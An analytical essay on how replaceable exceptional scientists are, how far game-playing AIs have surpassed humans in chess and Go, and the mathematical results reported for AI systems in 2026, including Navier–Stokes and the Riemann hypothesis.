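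*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009) followed every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists who stayed in departments with many dismissals did no worse afterwards than scientists in departments with none, even when the people they lost were outstanding. Losing a coauthor, who often worked at another university, did reduce output. The loss of a coauthor of average quality cut a physicist's output by about 13% and a chemist's by 16.5%, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. The summary of the published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), gives only the result for local colleagues, so the coauthor figures deserve less weight. In both the German and American studies, working in the same building as a star mattered little.

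Doctoral students were much more vulnerable. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, traced everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and measured the quality of each department by its professors' average citations. A one-standard-deviation fall in quality lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11.

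Some of this may reflect lost connections as well as worse teaching, since a student whose supervisor fled also lost a powerful referee. The number of professorships was limited, so when one student missed out, another probably got the post. The citation figures suggest a real loss of research as well, though they can't show how large it was.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. According to Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science citation database, departments that lost scientists were still doing worse fifty years later.

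This is compatible with the finding that the remaining colleagues worked as well as before. A department loses the papers its dismissed members would have written there, struggles to hire anyone as good, and then trains weaker successors. But the world does not necessarily lose what the department loses, because most of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad.

### Émigrés in the United States

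Many of the chemists who fled Germany went to the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patents in the areas of chemistry where these émigrés had worked to patents in areas where only other German chemists had worked. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' areas relative to the others. The increase came mainly from inventors who were new to those areas rather than from higher output by those already there. Like the newcomers who replaced star scientists who had died, some of these inventors may have left other areas of chemistry. If so, 31% overstates the gain to American invention as a whole.

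The arrival of Soviet mathematicians had a very different effect. For decades, the Soviet government had opened scientists' letters, restricted their travel and controlled where they published, so Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different areas. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, many to the United States, and American specialists in integral equations suddenly faced far more competition than American statisticians did.

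Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that the American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' published less than their earlier careers would have predicted. These Americans also wrote fewer very highly cited papers, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the lost output, but there was no sign that they greatly increased the total. Students supervised by émigrés did better than others at the same universities, but students of American supervisors in the same fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

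The likely reason is that American mathematics had a roughly fixed number of jobs and journal pages, and readers had limited time. An excellent newcomer could bring new ideas to a field and still push someone else out of it. The study measured careers and publications, so it can't rule out that the quality of the ideas improved more than those measures show. Some American mathematicians at the time thought the newcomers had brought something new.

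During the decades when Soviet and American mathematicians were separated, each group developed strengths the other lacked. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school of mathematics in Moscow from the 1930s, which attracted the teenage prodigy Vladimir Arnold in the 1950s. American mathematicians, who had no equivalent pair, did far less in Kolmogorov and Arnold's areas than the size of their profession would suggest. The Soviet Union never matched the American work on the topology of manifolds that John Milnor and Raoul Bott began. These gaps were still there in the 1980s, which is evidence against the idea that any able community eventually produces the same mathematics. Funding and politics explain some of the gaps, such as the Soviet weakness in computing and statistics, so it is hard to say how many depended on individual founders.

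### Discoveries made more than once

The opposite view is that discoveries come when a field is ready for them, whoever is working in it. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) are the most famous examples. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

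A list of repeated discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate the missing part. He imagined 1,000 people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples:

| People reaching for the same apple | Apples expected | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
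| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |

The close match in absolute numbers is a coincidence, since nobody knows how many discoveries Merton's cases were drawn from, but the proportions are more informative. If they reflect a process like Price's, about 58% of the discoveries made have only one discoverer, and more than a third of the discoveries within reach are not made. Merton found more cases with five or more discoverers than the model predicts, which suggests that some discoveries are much easier than others. The model may understate how replaceable discoverers are, because scientists usually abandon a problem once someone else publishes the answer.

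Relativity is the usual example of both kinds of discovery, since others were close to the special theory but not to the general one. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of the equations of special relativity by 1905. Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, when few others were trying. Astronomers had known since 1859 about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but it had not led anyone else to the theory. Yet the mathematician David Hilbert, after hearing Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915, arrived at essentially the same equations within days of him that November. Einstein's choice of problem and his way of setting it up therefore seem to have been harder to replace than the ability to finish the calculation.

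Merton thought great scientists were important even when other people made the same discoveries. He counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that others also made, but it took about 30 scientists to make them, including several great physicists. On this view, one exceptional scientist does the work of many, and a large enough group can replace that scientist.

### Why the results differ

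How replaceable top scientists are depends a lot on who has to replace them and with what. Scientists who share a star's topic lose a source of ideas, and younger ones lose the most. In the American study, losses were smaller for older coauthors and undetectable in those more than 25 years past their final degree. This helps explain why German doctoral students suffered badly while established colleagues didn't.

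A topic that loses a top scientist recovers more easily when other researchers can move into it. Topics in American biomedicine recovered in about five years, but the country's medical schools employed more than 200,000 people, many of whom could move into a promising area. Soviet and American mathematicians couldn't move so freely between their two communities, and some gaps lasted for decades. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn that their biomedical results may not apply to fields such as particle physics, where newcomers need access to a few very expensive machines.

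Arriving scientists seem to crowd out others only when the number of places is fixed. Mathematicians compete for limited professorships and journal pages, but chemical patents have no similar limit. This may be why Soviet mathematicians displaced Americans, while German chemists drew more Americans into their fields.

None of these studies is a good test of what happens when the very best scientists arrive or leave. The American stars came from the top 5% of life scientists, a level far below Einstein or Kolmogorov. When one died, hundreds of others about as good remained. Coauthors of the most heavily cited stars seemed to lose more (about 11%, versus 3% for the rest), but the difference is only weakly significant. The evidence that truly exceptional people are irreplaceable comes mainly from a few historical cases.

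### What carries over to an AI

The Soviet émigrés pushed other mathematicians out of jobs, but an AI could add to mathematics without needing a professorship. The émigrés' small effect on total output is therefore not a good guide to what AI would add. But if mathematicians have time to absorb only so many new theorems a year, papers by AI could crowd out papers by people even if nobody loses a post.

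Copying would also make a star's help available to everyone. The star-death studies give a rough estimate of the benefit. If losing a link to a star reduces a scientist's output by 5–8%, then giving every scientist such a link might raise output by 5–9%, or by about 20% for those whose topics match most closely. That would be useful but would not transform science. An AI that was always available might help more, since the typical coauthor had written only one paper with the star. Even so, an AI no better than these stars would have to transform science mainly through its own discoveries rather than by helping people with theirs.

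If ten times as many people reached at random for Price's 1,000 apples, almost none would be left. This suggests that many copies of a human-level AI could quickly make most of the discoveries already within reach, including the third or so that people would have missed. After that, more copies would mostly repeat each other's work until those discoveries brought new ones within reach. An AI more capable than people could also reach discoveries that no person was close to making. But making ordinary discoveries sooner would matter too. If AI made ten years' worth of them every year, science would move ten times as fast, even if people would eventually have made every one.

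The copies might also be too alike. Fields seem to have gained from outsiders' ideas, and a million copies of one AI would have the same training and perhaps the same blind spots. If people avoided topics that an AI dominated, as they seem to have avoided competing with stars, a field could lose the variety that outsiders bring. Running several different AI systems would reduce this risk if they actually thought differently.

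Waldinger's comparison with the bombing suggests that in the 1930s and 1940s good scientists were harder to replace than laboratories. This gives some support to the idea that better thinking alone would speed up science, but much of today's research relies on far more expensive equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) point out in *The returns to physical capital* that economists have studied the role of equipment in science much less than the role of people. An AI also needs equipment of its own, because every copy has to run on a chip.

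## Games in which machines have passed the best humans

Games can show what a system better than the best human achieves at a narrow kind of work, which studies of scientists can't show for science. Computers have been better than every person at chess for about twenty years, and beginners, champions and machines all have the same kind of rating.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is D points ahead of another, then

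expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 91%. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 99%. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to how far the result differed from the prediction. At the top level, beating an equal opponent earns 5 points, while beating someone 400 points weaker earns less than one.

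AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 Elo points, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which is 676 points higher. That lead implies an expected score of 98% against a player with Carlsen's record rating, and it is about a third of the distance from a beginner to Carlsen.

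The comparison is rough, because a rating only has meaning among players who play each other. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports, for example, that the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong has a blitz (fast chess) rating above 2700 with FIDE, the international chess federation, but above 2850 on the website Lichess and above 3200 on Chess.com. The best programs mostly play one another, so their ratings can be compared with human ones only indirectly.

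### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human. A program had reached beginner level by 1957, and the best program's rating passed the best human's in 2006. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player.

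The end point is just as debatable in other games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) sets it at 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. For the video game StarCraft, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) sets it at a win over a strong professional, not the world's best player. Korzekwa notes that the comparison depends on how quickly the program may issue commands.

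According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), AI passed the best human Go players in 2017. In May of that year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. In October, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which implies a gain of about 360 Elo points. Even if the May version was somewhat weaker than Ke Jie and won by luck, the October version was almost certainly stronger than he was.

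The time programs take to cross the human range varies more on tasks other than games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs needed only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on a test of labelling photographs. Programs that detect eye damage from diabetes began just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. General-purpose language models have improved quickly in many subjects at once. On tests of well-defined technical questions, the best models passed the average person in late 2022 and individual experts in 2025.

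| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | best human, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | beginner, 1956–61 | level with the champion, 1994 | 33–38 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | strong professional, 2018 | about 21 |
| Diabetic eye damage | just below expert | expert | about 10 |
| Labelling photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 |
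| Technical questions | average person, 2022 | individual expert, 2025 | about 3 |

Chess programs improved at nearly the same pace below and above the level of the best human. They gained about 43 rating points a year while rising from 800 to 2902, and about 47 a year from there to 3558. At 47 points a year, a program that has just drawn level with the best human needs about two years to reach an expected score of 64% against that player, and more than eight to reach 91%. A machine's edge could therefore stay small for years. Chess programs don't design their successors, though, so this record is no guide to what happens when an AI's own skill speeds up the next improvement.

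### Why the crossings seemed too slow

Machines' slow progress through the human range in these games is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's scale, which places an ordinary person and Einstein almost at the same point. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, discusses this conflict. Alexander had once thought that Go supported Yudkowsky, because the best Go program won a prize in 1997 for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. But Katja Grace's data then showed that programs had improved gradually for decades in many fields.

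Grace's own explanation was that harmful mutations make people differ a lot even though their brains share a design. Alexander accepted this as an explanation of why people differ, but not of why the differences are so large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

Another possibility was that brains aren't built for chess. Alexander compared the average player to a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it only runs the building game Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build an extremely slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Strong players might be people who can use more of their brain's computing power for chess. But driving relies on vision and movement, which brains are built for, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

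Perhaps machines were far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, so that their average fell within the human range. Alexander found it suspicious that this would happen so often. A reader gave the good answer that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, which is why there are none for tasks like adding up spreadsheets.

Alexander thought the best explanation was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is large. If a mouse scored 10 and a chimpanzee 20 on an imaginary scale, an average person might score 100 and Einstein 200. In that case, AI would take a long time to cross the human range in science too. But if evolution produced such a large gap so quickly, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

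Crossings since then have been faster, but the time a crossing takes is a poor measure of distance, because it depends on how many people work on the problem, how much computing power they have and whether they have found a good method. AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 version, went from random moves to superhuman play within days of training, but researchers had needed decades to find the method.

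The width of the human range also depends on which people are counted, because most of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts chess programs at 1631 points in 1984, and by 2006 they had reached 2902. At that average pace, going from professional level to the human record takes about 12 years rather than 49. The 12-year figure is more relevant to research, where an AI has to compete with trained scientists.

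### Playing without a rook or a queen

The largest handicap at which an engine still wins, such as starting without one of its pieces, gives an idea of how large a disadvantage its greater skill can overcome. If the engine already scores 98% in even games, winning another one doesn't show how much stronger it is.

*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the best chess engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will always find the best reply. If it starts a rook down, it evaluates every continuation as lost and doesn't favor the one that a person would find most difficult.

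Volunteers connected with the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero changed this by training it to exploit human mistakes. In the discussion under Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, members of the project explain that they generate 100,000 to 500,000 games between a handicapped network and networks that imitate people, then train Leela on the results. During a game, a technique called search contempt keeps the opponent's predicted moves at a human level, so Leela looks for positions that people are likely to misplay. This added about 150 Elo points against people online.

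The results since then would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. In the table, "3+2" means each player gets three minutes plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | won 14–2 |
| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | won 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3+2 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
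| a rook | 17 players rated 1900–2463 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| its queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3+1 | lost 14–20 |
| its queen | Jaan Ehlvest | 3+0 | won 3–1 |
| its queen | Hikaru Nakamura | bullet (about a minute each) | drew the match |

Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, expected the rook to make more of a difference, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). Larry Kaufman is a grandmaster who runs the bots on home computers. Ehlvest, once fifth in the world, was 63 when he played and thought he lost mainly because he moved too fast, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025). Xiong won his contest, in which Leela gave up its queen and he gave up one knight. Several other grandmasters tried, and none came close to an even score at 3+1.

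The slow games come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which is the most careful test because the players had prize money at stake and the organisers ruled out cheating. Online results are less reliable, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that they may favour Leela. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another engine, while some players lost with 92%. Leela kept positions complicated until small errors had cancelled out the advantage of the extra rook, much as small differences in reliability add up over a long task.

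### How much thinking time is worth

The time limit affects the result almost as much as the missing piece. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a player needs a FIDE rating of about 2400 to break even against Leela with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. In blitz games, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 without a rook, and even most of the world's top players lost.

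A strong chess player with time to think is still favored against a bot that starts without its queen. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman estimates that a human would need a rating of about 2350 to break even with the queen-odds bot in blitz, about 2550 at one minute plus a second per move, and around Nakamura's level at one minute with no extra time. Kaufman, who is 78, generally loses to it at blitz but wins when there is more time. These numbers go out of date quickly, since the project gave the bot a new network twice in the second half of 2025.

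The rook-odds games give a rough measure of how much extra thinking time improves a person's play. Leela's performance rating was about 600 points lower against people playing slowly than against people playing blitz. Over 60 moves, a slow player has about two hours and a blitz player has five minutes, so the slow player has 24 times as long. Each doubling of a person's thinking time was therefore worth about 130 points. Kaufman notes that the usual estimate for ordinary chess is nearer 500 points in total, or about 110 per doubling.

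If each doubling of thinking time adds 130 rating points, a person would need about 36 times as long, or about 72 hours per game, to make up the 676 points between Carlsen's record and the best program of 2020. The gains would probably shrink long before then. Still, the estimate suggests that a mind as good as a human champion's but a few dozen times faster could do much of what a far better mind could, which supports the view that fast human-level AI might be enough to transform science and society.

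### Opponents make mistakes, and nature doesn't

Odds chess is good evidence that a large advantage in skill can overcome a serious shortage of resources when the opponent is human. Leela can win from objectively lost positions only because people make mistakes. The 150 points from search contempt came from predicting those mistakes better, without any improvement in ordinary chess. An AI that negotiated with people or competed with them in business might also gain by predicting their mistakes.

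Most research has no opponent who can be confused into making mistakes, as a chess player can. If a laboratory lacks an instrument it needs, a more intelligent researcher may find a way around the problem, but can't count on an opponent's errors to make up for the missing instrument. The odds games are therefore a better guide to an AI's power over people than to its rate of discovery.

### What people learned from the machines

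Human players have improved since machines passed them. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* discusses a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who used a superhuman Go program to judge millions of moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these became better on average. Strong Go programs have been freely available since 2017, so players could study what a program would have played instead of their own moves, as well as the program's own games.

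This is evidence that the professionals' long plateau wasn't the limit of human ability in Go. Generations of professionals had missed good ideas that players could use once a machine found them. If the same is true in science, an AI that is better than human researchers could make discoveries itself and also make those researchers better. But Go players can test a new idea the same afternoon, and even after improving they were still far weaker than the programs.

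### Strong programs with weak spots

Because an Elo rating is a single number, it can hide a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the new program.

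The attacking program led KataGo to build a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't treat the ring as endangered until it was too late to save it. People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo without computer help during play. Training KataGo against the attack didn't fully remove the weakness.

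Leela has had milder trouble of this kind. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, posted three draws against the same rook-odds bot in the discussion under Kaufman's account of the Nakamura match. In each game Restrepo blocked the position with pawns and then moved one piece back and forth between two squares, a knight in the first game and the king in the other two. A draw with an extra rook is a modest result, but Nakamura lost 7 of his 14 games against the bot.

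A large average advantage doesn't guarantee good judgement in every situation. The Go attack took a deliberate search for a flaw that ordinary opponents had missed in years of playing KataGo. In research, where nobody is steering the AI towards its blind spots, such flaws might seldom matter. They would matter more in a conflict with people who were looking for them, or if thousands of copies shared a flaw and checked each other's work.

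### Where returns stop

Some games have a limit on how well anyone can play. In 2007 a team under the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer worked out how either side in draughts can avoid losing from the starting position. According to Plus, the work used an average of 50 computers a day and more than 200 at peak times. No superintelligence could beat a program that plays this way, just as it couldn't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. Tinsley's six draws with Chinook suggest that the best human was already close to the limit, so a stronger player could have shown little advantage over him.

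AI Impacts points out that a better player could still beat imperfect opponents more often. Kaufman expects chess bots that play with a handicap to keep improving much faster than engines can in standard chess, where the best engines already make few mistakes that matter. Whether extra ability still helps therefore depends on the task as well as the player.

Individual problems in science can have ceilings too. A theorem needs proving only once, and no solar panel can convert more than 100% of the light that reaches it into electricity. But unlike a solved game, a solved scientific problem often suggests others. Draughts therefore gives no reason to expect research as a whole to have a ceiling just above human level, though it does suggest that the value of outperforming humans will vary a lot from field to field.

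### Why games may mislead

Games are unusually favourable to machines. The rules never change, practice costs almost nothing, and every game ends in a clear result. Leela's developers could generate several hundred thousand practice games for one handicap. A biologist who wanted that many experiments on ageing mice would need an enormous budget and wait years for the first results. Much of the skill in research also lies in choosing which question to ask, which chess programs don't have to do.

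Ratings also exaggerate how much winning is worth outside a contest. A chess player who is slightly better on every move can win almost every game, and Elo ratings are calculated from the results of games, not the quality of the moves. Credit for scientific discoveries can exaggerate a small lead in the same way.

These objections apply less to some kinds of research, such as mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof as reliably as a chess move, and an AI can attempt proofs day and night without a laboratory. Mathematics should therefore be one of the first sciences in which an AI's advantage becomes visible.

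## What AI has done in mathematics and science

Between September and November 2026, AI systems passed the best humans at solving hard mathematical problems and settled several of the most famous open questions in mathematics. These results help show how much more intelligent than humans AI needs to be only if greater intelligence produced them, and AI has other advantages. It works fast, runs in many copies, and knows more fields than anyone can learn in a lifetime. This breadth is hard to classify as either greater intelligence or a separate advantage, since a person with unlimited time could read everything too.

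### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth could "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. The institute accepts either a proof that flows always stay smooth or a proof that some flow blows up under a smooth outside force.

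OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found a blow-up of this kind. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many agents at once, arranged in groups. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. As a warm-up problem, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours.

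The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used another AI tool to collect each group's best findings and pass them to the other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start. A different model spent 17 more hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

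The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), or very roughly 100 billion words. Someone talking at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. The Euler problem took about 5,000 agent-hours and Navier–Stokes up to 880,000. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

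The strategy came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser Diego Córdoba, who had spent several years building blow-ups out of infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) explains that each step adds a small, rapidly varying ripple to an existing flow, which amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates, just in time for the next step. By 2023 they had a blow-up in a version of the Euler equations, but adding up all the layers made the outside force too rough for the official problem. AI seems to have supplied the missing step, a way to keep the force smooth.

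The few people who knew the method well hadn't managed that step, but they had been trying for only a few years and could probably have done it with more time. The result is therefore better evidence of the AI's speed and the number of agents working at once than of greater ability than human experts. But the number of agents may not have been enough on its own, because OpenAI began the attempt only after its new model had shown a jump in ability. Running 10,000 agents on an older model would be a fair test of whether it was.

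The credit is in dispute. OpenAI's rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to prove a blow-up in the Euler equations under a smooth outside force, but they hadn't solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from this work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

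Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as being about whether researchers can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished discoveries. The dispute also affects how much of the result to credit to the model's own ideas. Even without a leak, the rumour was valuable because it suggested that problems this hard had become solvable.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge, again with heavy use of AI, released the stronger result that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their method as one of the expected paths. The method is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. Mathematicians already had this plan, so AI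 again helped mainly in carrying it out.

### Faster ways to multiply

Other results are harder to explain by speed and numbers. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) lists about a dozen and thinks any one of them could have been the result of the year in its area.

Two concern calculations that computers do constantly. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and since 1965 computers have done this for n samples in about n log n steps. It also gives a fast way to multiply large numbers. As *What AI math is like* (2026) explains, a computer transforms the digits of both numbers, multiplies the results position by position, transforms back and carries. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that multiplies n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, and most experts believed that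 nothing could beat it. OpenAI's method takes about

n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε = 2⁻¹⁸²

In practice this saves nothing. For numbers with a billion binary digits, the formula gives a saving of less than one part in 10⁵⁴, and the new method's overheads are far larger than that. *What AI math is like* describes most of AI's new algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they would outperform existing ones only on inputs larger than anyone will ever use.

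The proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm was a huge advance for theory. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, points out that the improvement is exponentially larger than the previous few, including his own. The new method builds directly on his earlier one, which he is one of very few people to understand in full detail. He concludes that AI now does the problem-solving part of mathematical research "far better than any human".

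On 24 November OpenAI settled almost exactly how many steps a Fourier transform requires. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof covers the standard theoretical model, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The minimum for n samples is about n × √(log n) steps. For a billion samples, log n is about 30 and its square root is about 5.5.

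Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised by the other half of the proof, which shows that no method in this model can do better. OpenAI proved a similar limit for multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers), showing that the best possible time grows as n^2.25. The record before October was about n^2.37, and many experts were confident that n² was achievable. Aaronson had never expected proving any limit above n² to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

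These results seem to reflect a real advantage. Trying many methods can find a fast one, but no number of failed attempts proves that a faster one doesn't exist. The multiplication result is less clear evidence, because experts thought it was false and so had little reason to look for it. Professional Go players similarly missed good moves for decades. AI may have benefited partly from not sharing the experts' beliefs.

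### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a rate that mathematicians can predict, and the hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from the prediction by much more than √x. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a related problem but couldn't prove the hypothesis. Alpöge announced a proof in November. Just before that, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

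Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives an unusually clear account of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system. One of the proofs, Stepanov's argument, depends on counting repeated zeros. For example, (x − 2)³ has a zero at x = 2 that counts three times. The argument is hard to adapt to ordinary whole numbers because detecting a repeated zero involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

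Alpöge combined two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart for whole numbers. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him after that. Its most startling suggestion was to chain together operations called theta lifts, each of which does the job of one repetition. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude proposed chaining √X of them.

The result is about 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in that language. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper. A mathematician who wrote ten finished pages every working day would need a century to produce that many. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a number theorist's view that the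 argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

The best mathematicians had tried for over 150 years, so it is hard to argue that they only needed a little more time. But the success may come more from breadth and stamina than from deeper ideas. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, and a shorter version appeared within five days. If the final version needs only a few new ideas, people may have been closer to a proof than the original's length suggests.

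The human contribution was also large. Alpöge guided Claude through months of work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do by itself.

### Other results of the autumn

One of OpenAI's October results is a proof that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers or fractions. Aaronson calls this question arguably the biggest open problem in computability theory, the study of which problems computers can solve at all. Like the limits on fast algorithms, the result applies to every possible method, so failed attempts alone could not have established it.

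Anthropic's AI found a new quantum attack on a type of lattice encryption, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

In late November, Anthropic proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, settling a conjecture from 1979. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. The coincidence resembles Merton's cases of repeated discovery and suggests that any system at that level could by then have proved the conjecture. The two companies may also have influenced each other's choice of problem, as they did in September.

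### Giving AI an IQ

One attempt to express these achievements as a single number starts from the American team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year and six make the team, so a team member is about one in 680,000. On the bell curve, that rarity corresponds to an IQ of 170, so this method gives the same number to an AI that performs as well as a team member.

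| Standard | Americans per year | Rarity | IQ equivalent | First AI to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualify for the AIME, an invitational exam | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | 2024 |
| Make the Olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | 2024 |
| Win a gold medal | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | 2025 |
| Get a perfect score | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | 2026 |

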